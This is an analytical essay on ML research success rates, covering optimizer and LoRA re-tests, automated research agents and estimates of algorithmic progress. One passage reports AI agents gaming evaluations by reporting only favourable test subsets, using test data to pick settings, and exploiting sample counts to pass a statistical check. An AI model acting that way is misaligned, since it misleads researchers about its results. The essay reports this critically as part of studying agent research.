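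Other comparisons also put the gain above 10%. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needs 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon across most training lengths. On a public leaderboard that Wen and colleagues cite, AdamW took 1.7 times as many steps as Muon to reach the target loss (5,625 versus 3,325). But the Muon entry was tuned and the AdamW entry was a single run, so some of that gap may come from a weak baseline.

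At around a billion parameters, Muon thus plausibly reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, with the higher figure depending on better scaling of its settings. The evidence that the gain must vanish in larger models is weak.

### Equal data, equal time and equal tuning

An optimizer that saves tokens is useful only if its steps aren't too slow. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on two language models of 18 and 34 million parameters and on two small image-classification tasks, trying 23 settings per optimizer for each task. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, it still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. Muon's optimizer step took more than half of the training time, while AdamW's took under 10%.

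They warn that the timing result may not apply to large models. Their batches had only 4,096 tokens, so each slow optimizer update used very little data. With batches of millions of tokens and better code, the optimizer step takes a much smaller share of training time.

Their results also show that Muon needs more tuning than AdamW. They measured how far a limited search would fall short of the best of the 23 settings. With one setting chosen at random, the shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With ten, it was under 1% for both. Someone who can try only one setting may therefore do better with AdamW, even if Muon is the better optimizer when tuned.

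The AlgoPerf competition, which grew out of the benchmark by Dahl and colleagues, measured how long optimizers took to reach a target score on a range of tasks, using the same hardware and a stated tuning budget. A version of Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won the contest for methods that allow tuning and was about 28% faster than the baseline (Kasimbeg and colleagues, 2025). Matrix-based optimizers can therefore reduce training time as well as the number of tokens needed, although these tasks covered much more than language models.

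### Tests at larger scale and adoption

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, tested these optimizers on much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, trained on one to three trillion tokens. The largest was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it used just 8 billion parameters per token. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower training loss than AdamW. They also kept working well with very large batches, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a company spread a run over more chips.

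This test did not tune the optimizers equally. The researchers chose learning rates by matching the typical size of the updates across optimizers, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider wrong for Muon and that could have held it back. Other choices helped Muon. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, it used twice AdamW's batch size, and only Muon started with small batches that grew over time. In downstream tests of that model, Muon scored higher than AdamW on coding (63.5% to 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% to 84.0%).

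A fairer comparison used equal batch sizes on a 30-billion-parameter model. Muon scored 82.5% on mathematics and AdamW 79.7%, and they tied on coding at 62.2%. These results don't show the decline that Wen and colleagues predicted for larger models, but they also don't reliably measure the size of the gain.

Companies have meanwhile adopted Muon on a large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens with Muon, chosen to make training faster and more stable. According to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026), most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use Muon, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In 2025, Wen and colleagues named only one notable large model trained with a new optimizer, an earlier Kimi model.

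These companies' use of Muon is good evidence that it is useful, because they pay for the compute and would lose a lot by choosing a worse optimizer. It is weaker evidence of how useful Muon is, because companies may choose it for its stability or its tolerance of large batches, and they can copy one another. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra still used AdamW.

Switching optimizers also causes problems that a benchmark of small, simple models wouldn't show. In his experiments, Hernanz found that Muon made it harder to spread tokens evenly in the first mixture-of-experts layer. Early in training, the busiest sub-network received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. On the smaller of his two models, halving Muon's tuned learning rate removed most of the extra difficulty and slightly improved the loss. He had tuned that rate on shorter runs, so even a properly tuned setting can need adjusting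 for longer ones.

### LoRA variants and the learning rate

The same problem runs through research on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

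Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, and α is a scaling factor. The rank r is the smaller dimension of A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 16 trains about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

LoRA is now the standard method for efficient fine-tuning, and researchers have proposed dozens of improvements. PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest directions of W, and the PiSSA paper reported about 10% better accuracy on a mathematics test. DoRA learns the size and direction of each change separately, and reportedly improved common-sense reasoning by 37.2%. A later method, LoFT, reportedly improved on DoRA by another 40.0%.

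*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers on such variants. Of these, 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Lee and colleagues then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, including these three, on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, common-sense reasoning, coding and following instructions. Once they tuned the learning rate for each method, the methods' best scores were within 1–2% of one another. In a mathematics test on the smallest model, where they tried learning rates across a thousandfold range, all ten methods finished within 0.84 percentage points of one another, and the best beat the second best by 0.02 points.

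However, the methods needed very different learning rates, with PiSSA's best rate about a tenth of ordinary LoRA's. Lee and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss around the starting point. A large step overshoots where the loss curves sharply, so the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the largest curvature, and PiSSA starts where the curvature is larger. PiSSA can therefore look better than LoRA at a low shared learning rate and worse at a high one, even though the two perform about equally well when tuned.

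*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the same conclusion after more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on language and image tasks. With suitable settings, ordinary LoRA matched or beat most of them. A few variants may be real improvements, and Lee and colleagues also saw small differences that depended on the rank. But neither study supports gains nearly as large as those in the original papers.

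### What a 10% saving is worth

The LoRA variants and the optimizers both fell short of their inventors' claims, but the best optimizers still have an advantage after tuning. The value of a 10% advantage depends on the size of the training run.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's largest model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁵ operations in total. If Muon's speed-up was only 1.1, AdamW would have needed another 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. Those tokens would have taken about 10²⁴ more operations, enough to train some 5,600 models of 1.2 billion parameters on the Chinchilla amount of data.

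A laboratory could spend those 5,600 runs on research instead. If tuning and testing one idea took 50 runs, the laboratory could test about 110 ideas and break even if a single one gave a 10% saving on one large run. Every later run that used the same idea would save more compute. The real break-even point is higher, because this estimate leaves out staff time, extra time per step and the larger runs needed to confirm the gain. Even so, a success rate of a few per cent can more than justify the testing when the final run is this large.

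The definition of success therefore matters even more here than it did for Transformer changes. None of the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested delivered a claimed twofold speed-up, but seven of ten beat a well-tuned AdamW by some amount in small models. A company about to train a very large model might count a saving of just a few per cent as success, as long as it holds at full size. A gain that small is about the size of the error left by careful tuning, so detecting it takes very precise tests.

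## How often ideas work when automated agents test them

The re-tests cover published ideas, which researchers hoped would work and which had already passed peer review. AI agents, language models that can edit files and run programs on their own, offer a different kind of evidence. An agent can log every change it tries, including failures, and has no paper to promote. If good ideas look scarce only because of how people publish, a larger share of the agents' ideas should work.

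### The loop and its results

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent tries to improve the training code of nanochat, his small language model. According to the website Garry's List, the system has three files. One prepares the data and never changes. The second, which the agent can edit, is about 630 lines long and contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. The third contains Karpathy's instructions in plain English.

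The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the validation score. It keeps the change if the score has improved and otherwise restores the previous version, then tries something else.

Fortune (2026) reports that in one two-day run, an automated agent tried 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, or 3%. Together, those changes also made a larger model train 11% faster. Garry's List reports higher rates for two other sessions, in which the agent kept 29 of 276 changes (11%) and 15 of 83 (18%). The 15 may include the unchanged starting code, in which case the agent kept only 14 changes.

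Changes helped far more often in AutoSOTA, where an agent starts from the code behind a state-of-the-art paper and tries to beat the paper's score. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed AutoSOTA's public logs and found that 70% of changes helped in the first two iterations and 43% from the sixth onwards.

| Loop | Share of changes that "worked" |
|---|---|
| Autoresearch, 700 changes | 3% |
| Autoresearch, 276 changes | 11% |
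| Autoresearch, 83 changes | 18% |
| AutoSOTA, iterations 1–2 | 70% |
| AutoSOTA, iteration 6 onwards | 43% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the difference comes from how polished the code was at the start. Researchers can stop improving a paper's code once it beats the competition, whereas nanochat is a project about training a model as quickly as possible. adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that training GPT-2 took 168 hours in 2019, while nanochat reached the same quality in 2.02 hours even before the agent started. Few easy improvements were left for the agent to find. The AutoSOTA rates also fall as each loop uses up the easy improvements in its code.

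The gains also shrank, which matters more than the drop in the success rate from 70% to 43%. Ji and Ding count a change as having worked if it improves the score at all, and the average gain from a change that worked fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If we count failures as zero, because the loop discards them, the average gain per test fell by a factor of about 20, from about 2.5% (70% of 3.6%) to 0.13% (43% of 0.3%).

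Karpathy's successes were small too. The 20 changes cut nanochat's training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.12. If their effects multiply, each change contributed about 0.6% on average. If none of them slowed training, at most five could have given a gain of 2% or more. The success rate would therefore be below 1% if success required a gain of at least 2%.

Noise can raise the success rate. If any improvement counts, a change that does nothing beats a fresh run of the baseline about half the time. AutoSOTA counts crashes as failures, so if 14% of changes crashed and the rest did nothing, 43% would still count as successes, the same as the rate from the sixth iteration onwards.

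Luck matters less if the loop compares each change with a stored score instead of rerunning the baseline. The first worthless change then beats the stored score half the time, the second sets a new record a third of the time, the third a quarter of the time, and so on. Out of 276 worthless changes in a row, only about five would set a record. But a large real improvement restarts this process, because the new stored score comes from a single run and the next worthless change again has about an even chance of beating it.

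If 6 of the 276 changes in Karpathy's second session were large real improvements, evenly spaced, and the other 270 did nothing, luck would add about 23 false successes. The total would be 29, the number reported, but the true success rate would be 2%, not 11%. This is an extreme case, because many changes do harm and would rarely pass by luck, but it shows that the number of changes a loop keeps is a poor guide to how many are real. adlrocha reports that some gains from one of Karpathy's sessions did not replicate in the next.

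The earlier formula for testers who report every result, p = (w − f)/(power − f), shows which of these rates are informative. With a power of 0.8, AutoSOTA's later rate (w) of 43% implies a true success rate (p) of 47% if a worthless change has a 10% chance of winning (f), but only 7.5% if that chance is 40%. The 3% from Karpathy's long run is much easier to interpret, because the true rate is low whatever the value of f. It is at most 3.6% with a power of 0.8, or about 10% if the test detects only 30% of real improvements.

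### How many kept changes are false

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often an automated loop keeps a change that doesn't help. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples in every round to decide which changes to keep. The researchers then tested every kept change on 50,000 other examples and called it false if it brought no improvement.

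The researchers tested five rules for keeping changes, modelled on existing self-improving systems. With the worst rule, 20.7% of the kept changes were false. The simplest rule keeps the best of the eight changes if it beats the current version. More data helped this rule only a little. Over 30 runs, it made 75 false choices with 2,000 examples and 71 with 10,000.

Sun and colleagues identify three causes. A stricter threshold can deal with two of them, the winner's curse among the eight candidates and the many chances for an error in 200 rounds. The third is reusing the examples. The model proposes more of what scored well, so its later proposals increasingly fit the quirks of those examples. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow for this, because they assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidates.

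Their remedy, REUSE, hides the scores. The model learns only which change the loop kept, if any, so its proposals can depend on the test examples only through the list of past decisions. REUSE counts every list that could have arisen and divides a total error budget, α, among all the comparisons these lists could lead to. In round t, with K candidates and p changes already kept, each comparison gets

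$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of rounds in which the p changes were kept, and the power of K counts the possibilities for which candidate won each time and which one is now being tested. The other factors divide the budget among rounds and numbers of kept changes. With a total budget of 5% and eight candidates, a comparison in the first round gets 0.0016. By round 100, after three kept changes, it gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so keeping another change requires extremely strong evidence.

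REUSE kept no false changes in 60 runs. With 2,000 examples, it improved accuracy almost as much as the simplest rule did, by 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. REUSE kept 3.2 changes per run, while the simplest rule kept 13.0, of which about 2.5 were false. Most of the other extra changes were small real gains. Two loops can therefore make nearly the same progress even when one records four times as many successes.

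A much simpler fix, requiring each change to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, also removed most of the errors. With 2,000 examples, the loop kept only 4 false changes in 30 runs, though the final improvement was a little smaller, at 6.45 points. All these figures come from one simple classification task, so the share of false changes could be quite different in language-model training.

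### Do agents find ideas or only tune?

Garry's List names some of the changes kept from the 83-change session, and most of them are new values for existing settings. The agent halved the batch size, lengthened the final decay of the learning rate, raised two other learning rates and shortened the stretch of text that some attention layers can see. A smaller batch also gave the largest single gain in Ji and Ding's own experiments with nanochat. Critics quoted by Fortune said Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for good models and settings that large companies had used for years.

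If so, many of the agent's successes are the kind of gain that disappears in re-tests. A researcher who let the agent tune only the new method in a comparison could have made a worthless method look 11% faster.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, tested directly how much of an agent's gain comes from tuning. They gave four agents 20 scientific benchmarks from fields ranging from genomics to astronomy, along with the best published model for each. An agent had twelve hours and eight GPUs to improve each model, without seeing the final test data. At least one agent beat the published model on every benchmark. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, though its median gain was about 5.6%.

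A restricted version of this agent also ran on six of the benchmarks, with the same time and hardware. It could tune the settings in the original configuration but could not change the model's design or loss function.

| Task | Did the original paper tune the model? | Full agent, average of four runs | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical events | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DNA activity | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
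| Dark-matter signals | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Chemical mixtures | Yes, by systematic search | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Images of Mars | Yes, by systematic search | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| Power grids | Yes, by systematic search | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone achieved less than half of the full agent's gain on every task, but half of the 20 published models had already been tuned, which left the agent less to gain from more tuning. In the table, tuning achieved nearly half of the full gain on the two untuned models and about a tenth on the three that had already been tuned by systematic search. Six benchmarks are too few to be sure of this pattern, but it suggests that tuning accounts for about half of an agent's gains on untuned code, and that on tuned code the agent has to find other improvements.

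When agents went beyond tuning, they rarely used a new idea. On the Mars images, the agent replaced an object detector with another well-known one that suited the task better. On the power grids, it added the error measure used in the evaluation to the training loss, along with other changes. This took some insight, and the agent managed it in only two of four runs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains came almost entirely from familiar engineering tricks.

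### The same ideas in different hands

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 AI models on one problem over 153 runs. Without internet access, the agents had to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, mainly by improving its optimizer. The starting code took 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of that gap, while several others closed less than 10%.

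To claim a record in this test, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand attempts. These records are therefore much more reliable than changes that a loop kept after a single run.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones, and the large differences in results came mostly from how well the models tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice missed a useful form of normalization because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising. In 42 runs, agents discovered that repeating a training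 run with the same seed changes the loss slightly, but much less than a new seed does. By comparing two recipes on the same seed, they could detect smaller differences without extra compute.

The strongest models also revisited earlier results. Opus 5 retried a setting that had failed, after other parts of the recipe had changed, and it led to a new record. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had produced an earlier record, because a new form of normalization had made them useless. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. The same idea can therefore count as a failure in one agent's log and a success in another's, or as both in the same log, so a success rate depends on the tester's skill as well as the quality of the ideas.

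Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on the same problem, in which two agents cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This took about 10,000 training runs and about 14,000 GPU-hours over two weeks. The agents were good at trying many settings and combining known methods but weak at finding new ones, and they relied on new human records to keep improving.

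### What this means for the incentive explanation

An agent trying to raise its score can behave much like a researcher trying to publish a paper. Before building their protected test, Zhong and colleagues ran an agent on 12 tasks with the original research code. It gamed the evaluation on 5 of them, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set or by using test data to choose settings. In earlier experiments at Prime Intellect, agents exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. AutoSOTA also starts from research code, so some of its successes could have similar causes. Keeping a complete log removes publication bias, but researchers still have to prevent the agent from choosing its own evidence.

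AutoSOTA's high rates support one part of the incentive explanation. If most of the first changes an agent tries can improve a state-of-the-art paper's code, by an average of 3.6%, the original researchers probably didn't make some easy improvements. That makes their code a weak baseline, which helps explain why so many published gains vanish under fair tuning, but it doesn't mean that good new ideas are common.

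The low success rates on nanochat support the view that working ideas are scarce. Nobody filtered those results for publication, the code was already well tuned, and only 3% of changes helped in the longest run, most of them very slightly. If filtering for publication were the main reason that ideas seem to fail, the rate should have been much higher. The evidence is limited to short training runs of one small model, though, and these may have missed improvements that take longer to show.

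The evidence also comes from agents' ideas, which differ from those of human researchers. An agent can try a slightly different learning rate because the test takes only minutes, while a researcher who expects to spend weeks on an idea will usually choose more carefully. People have also produced bigger ideas in the same setting than any agent in these experiments did. METR (2026) credits agents with four recent records in the main nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, but notes that human contributors' work there included the optimizer Muon.

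The quality of an agent's ideas also depends on its instructions. Zhong and colleagues wrote short guides telling agents to read the scientific literature first, try bold ideas before safe ones, and check every hour whether they had gone back to tuning. With these guides, the average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. They developed the guides by studying failures on the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, the 3% from Karpathy's run may reflect what his agent tried as much as how many good ideas were left to find.

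## How efficiency can rise fast while most ideas fail

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as 22,000 times more compute would have. Such fast progress is surprising if only a few per cent of ideas work and most of those add very little. The estimate may be much too high, but there are also several ways for a field to progress quickly while most of its ideas fail.

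### Where the 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues gathered published scores for about 231 language models on Penn Treebank and text from Wikipedia. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, and that these gains grow by fixed percentages each year. They estimated the percentages by fitting the formula to the scores. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

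The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a similar rate over the whole period. Small differences in the rate compound, so over nine years that interval corresponds to total gains from about 190-fold to about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

The fit can also attribute gains to algorithms when they came from more data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with weaker algorithms compensate by using more data, data looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes the improvement to the passage of time instead. In experiments with fixed algorithms, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. Their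 formula divides by β, so the yearly rate could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the total gain would be about 3 times instead of 22,000 times.

Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The bias would reverse if the labs with the best algorithms also used the most data. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 93% or 16.5%, depending on the direction of the correlation. So the historical scores are consistent with fast progress but can't establish how fast it was.

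### Many small successes

A low success rate doesn't prevent fast progress if people try enough ideas. If each success improves efficiency by a share g, and a share p of ideas succeed, a threefold gain takes

$$\text{successes}=\frac{\ln 3}{\ln(1+g)}\qquad\qquad \text{trials}=\frac{\text{successes}}{p}$$

| Gain per success | Successes needed | Trials at a 3% success rate | Trials at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
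| 0.6% | 184 | 6,100 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 110 | 3,700 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 23 | 750 | 230 |
| 20% | 6 | 200 | 60 |

A field with thousands of researchers can manage any of these in a year. Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes in two days, though only on a small model. At that pace it would try 3,700 in under two weeks. Finding enough different improvements is harder. The agent's successful changes were worth about 0.6% each, and easy improvements run out.

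Many small improvements in the nanoGPT speedrun have added up to a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimated that the contest's records amount to a gain of about 1.6 times a year with the data and model size held fixed. If each successful idea raises efficiency by 5%, that rate takes about 10 successes a year, or about 320 trials if 3% of them succeed. The yearly figure depends on treating the contest's starting recipe as 2019 technology. Contestants made the whole gain in about two years, presumably with the help of techniques that others had published since 2019.

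In the contest's medium-sized track, most records beat the previous one by a modest factor, and a single record brought most of the gain. Gundlach takes this as support for the view that a few great algorithms drive progress. But that record mainly brought in changes that contestants had already found one by one in the small track, so it fits the view that progress comes from many small successes at least as well. Some of the changes may be tricks that work only at one size.

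### Gains that do not multiply

The arithmetic above assumes that gains multiply, so a twofold gain and a threefold gain together make a sixfold gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss.

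| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each part of a layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Plain gradient steps with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, a feed-forward block without a gate | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original schedule | under 1.05 |

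They then reversed four changes at once: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as a tuned LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Both comparisons mostly reflect the same shortfall, because the 21.7 includes the 3.55.

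A likely reason is that components depend on one another, so removing one from a design built around it can hurt more than adding it originally helped. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

If successes combined as poorly as in the LSTM comparison, their total gain would be about two-thirds of the sum of their separate gains, measured in logs. A threefold gain from 5% improvements would then take about 34 successes instead of 23, and 1,100 trials instead of 750. This correction applies to ideas that different teams test separately. A loop like Karpathy's tests each change on top of the ones it has kept, so its measured gains already account for the overlap.

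All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied this by rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts models (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6). The total is about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

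To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues let the compute-equivalent gain vary with compute. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss, and a new method needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. A change is scale-dependent if f rises or falls with C, and scale-independent if f is the same for small and large models.

They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted these curves:

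$$L_{\text{Transformer}}=1.9+86.2\,C^{-0.093}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C)\;\propto\;C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}\approx C^{0.28}$$

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. In their measurements, the advantage was 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower loss that takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute to reach. The older and newer Transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later changes as scale-independent.

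Their second scale-dependent change is a better balance between model size and data. A 2020 rule put most extra compute into more parameters, while the 2022 Chinchilla rule increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for fairly small models, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow.

Extended to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gains were:

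| Change | Gain | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | 9% |
| Later changes to the Transformer | 1.3 | 3% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply in this reconstruction. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, so most of the progress came from very few successes. Small experiments would have undervalued both changes.

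Scale dependence can also make progress appear when nobody has invented anything. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, and researchers change nothing but scale in between. A method like Ho and colleagues' would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even though the Transformer already existed at the start. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever-larger models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

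Some of the measured efficiency gain depends on growing compute, which weakens the case that research savings compound on fixed hardware. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, used figures from an earlier version of the reconstruction, which ran to 2025 and gave a total gain of 21,400-fold. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that 155-fold gain still comes from the Transformer. Forethought's earlier argument for acceleration used a doubling time of about six months. If much of that pace came from growing compute, a laboratory with fixed hardware couldn't count on it. Tillman adds that past progress may be a poor guide to future progress in either direction, because larger models may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile.

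### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest Transformers in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTMs about 20 million. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and calls the extrapolation heroic. By these figures, an LSTM would need about 10²⁵ operations to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²², so the extrapolation assumes that the LSTM's scaling curve holds over eight orders of magnitude.

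The estimated efficiency gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times (352 × 3.7) as much compute to match a 2023-scale Transformer. If the LSTM used the 2023 amount of compute instead, the same curves imply that a Transformer could match it with about 1/230 as much.

Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. If the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If only the exponent changes, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total in every case, so there is better evidence that the gains are concentrated in those changes than for any particular total.

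The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Melis and colleagues had used about 1,500 trials to tune a single LSTM, whereas Gundlach and colleagues took most settings from that work and mainly tuned the learning rate. They also trained the LSTM on stretches of 32 tokens and the Transformer on stretches of 128. They acknowledge that tuning the LSTM thoroughly at every size might improve its scaling.

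Results from larger models suggest that the Transformer's advantage is real, whatever its exact size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency, based on the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to match or beat a system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and the larger one roughly matched a group of models that had used about 50 times its compute. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives a single figure of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The translation comparison relies on other teams' published systems, which the Transformer's inventors did not retune.

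Gundlach and colleagues compare their total of 3,360 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000 and find a 6.5-fold gap. But their total covers 2012 to 2023, two years more than Ho and colleagues' does. At the yearly rate they quote for Ho and colleagues, 2.83-fold, eleven years would give about 93,000, and the gap would be nearly 28-fold. With a gap that large, better data and many small successes could have contributed a lot.

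### How much comes from better data

The re-tests of architectures and optimizers held the training data fixed, but the historical estimates include improvements in data. This difference may explain some of the puzzle. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public datasets, with one recipe and one dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ operations per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

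Here too, the gains from recipe and data did not multiply. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, but the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would have multiplied to 44-fold. Patel and Han still call the two mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

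The advantage of better data may also be smaller in large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can absorb so little, while large ones benefit from sheer quantity. Gundlach argues that part of the apparent gain comes from how people use data. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and a larger dataset of similar quality would have helped. He guesses that quality alone accounted for a gain of 2 to 4 times. Newer recipes also let people train larger models without breakdowns, which doesn't show up as a saving in a small run.

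### Newer estimates

Estimates that include the most recent models are mostly higher, partly because they use benchmarks instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much the score rises with compute alone, and credited the rest of the improvement to algorithms and data. The result depends heavily on the family, with Llama 2 implying a fourfold gain per year and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain.

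Epoch AI's review adds a guess for post-training, which is everything done after a model has learned to predict text, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues leave out post-training, but they cite an estimate that would make the switch to reasoning models another very large success. By that estimate, the switch was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models take more compute to run.

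MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute is needed each year to reach an existing capability level. Catching up can be much easier than advancing, because developers can train a new model on the outputs of an older one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the cost of running models, not the cost of training them.

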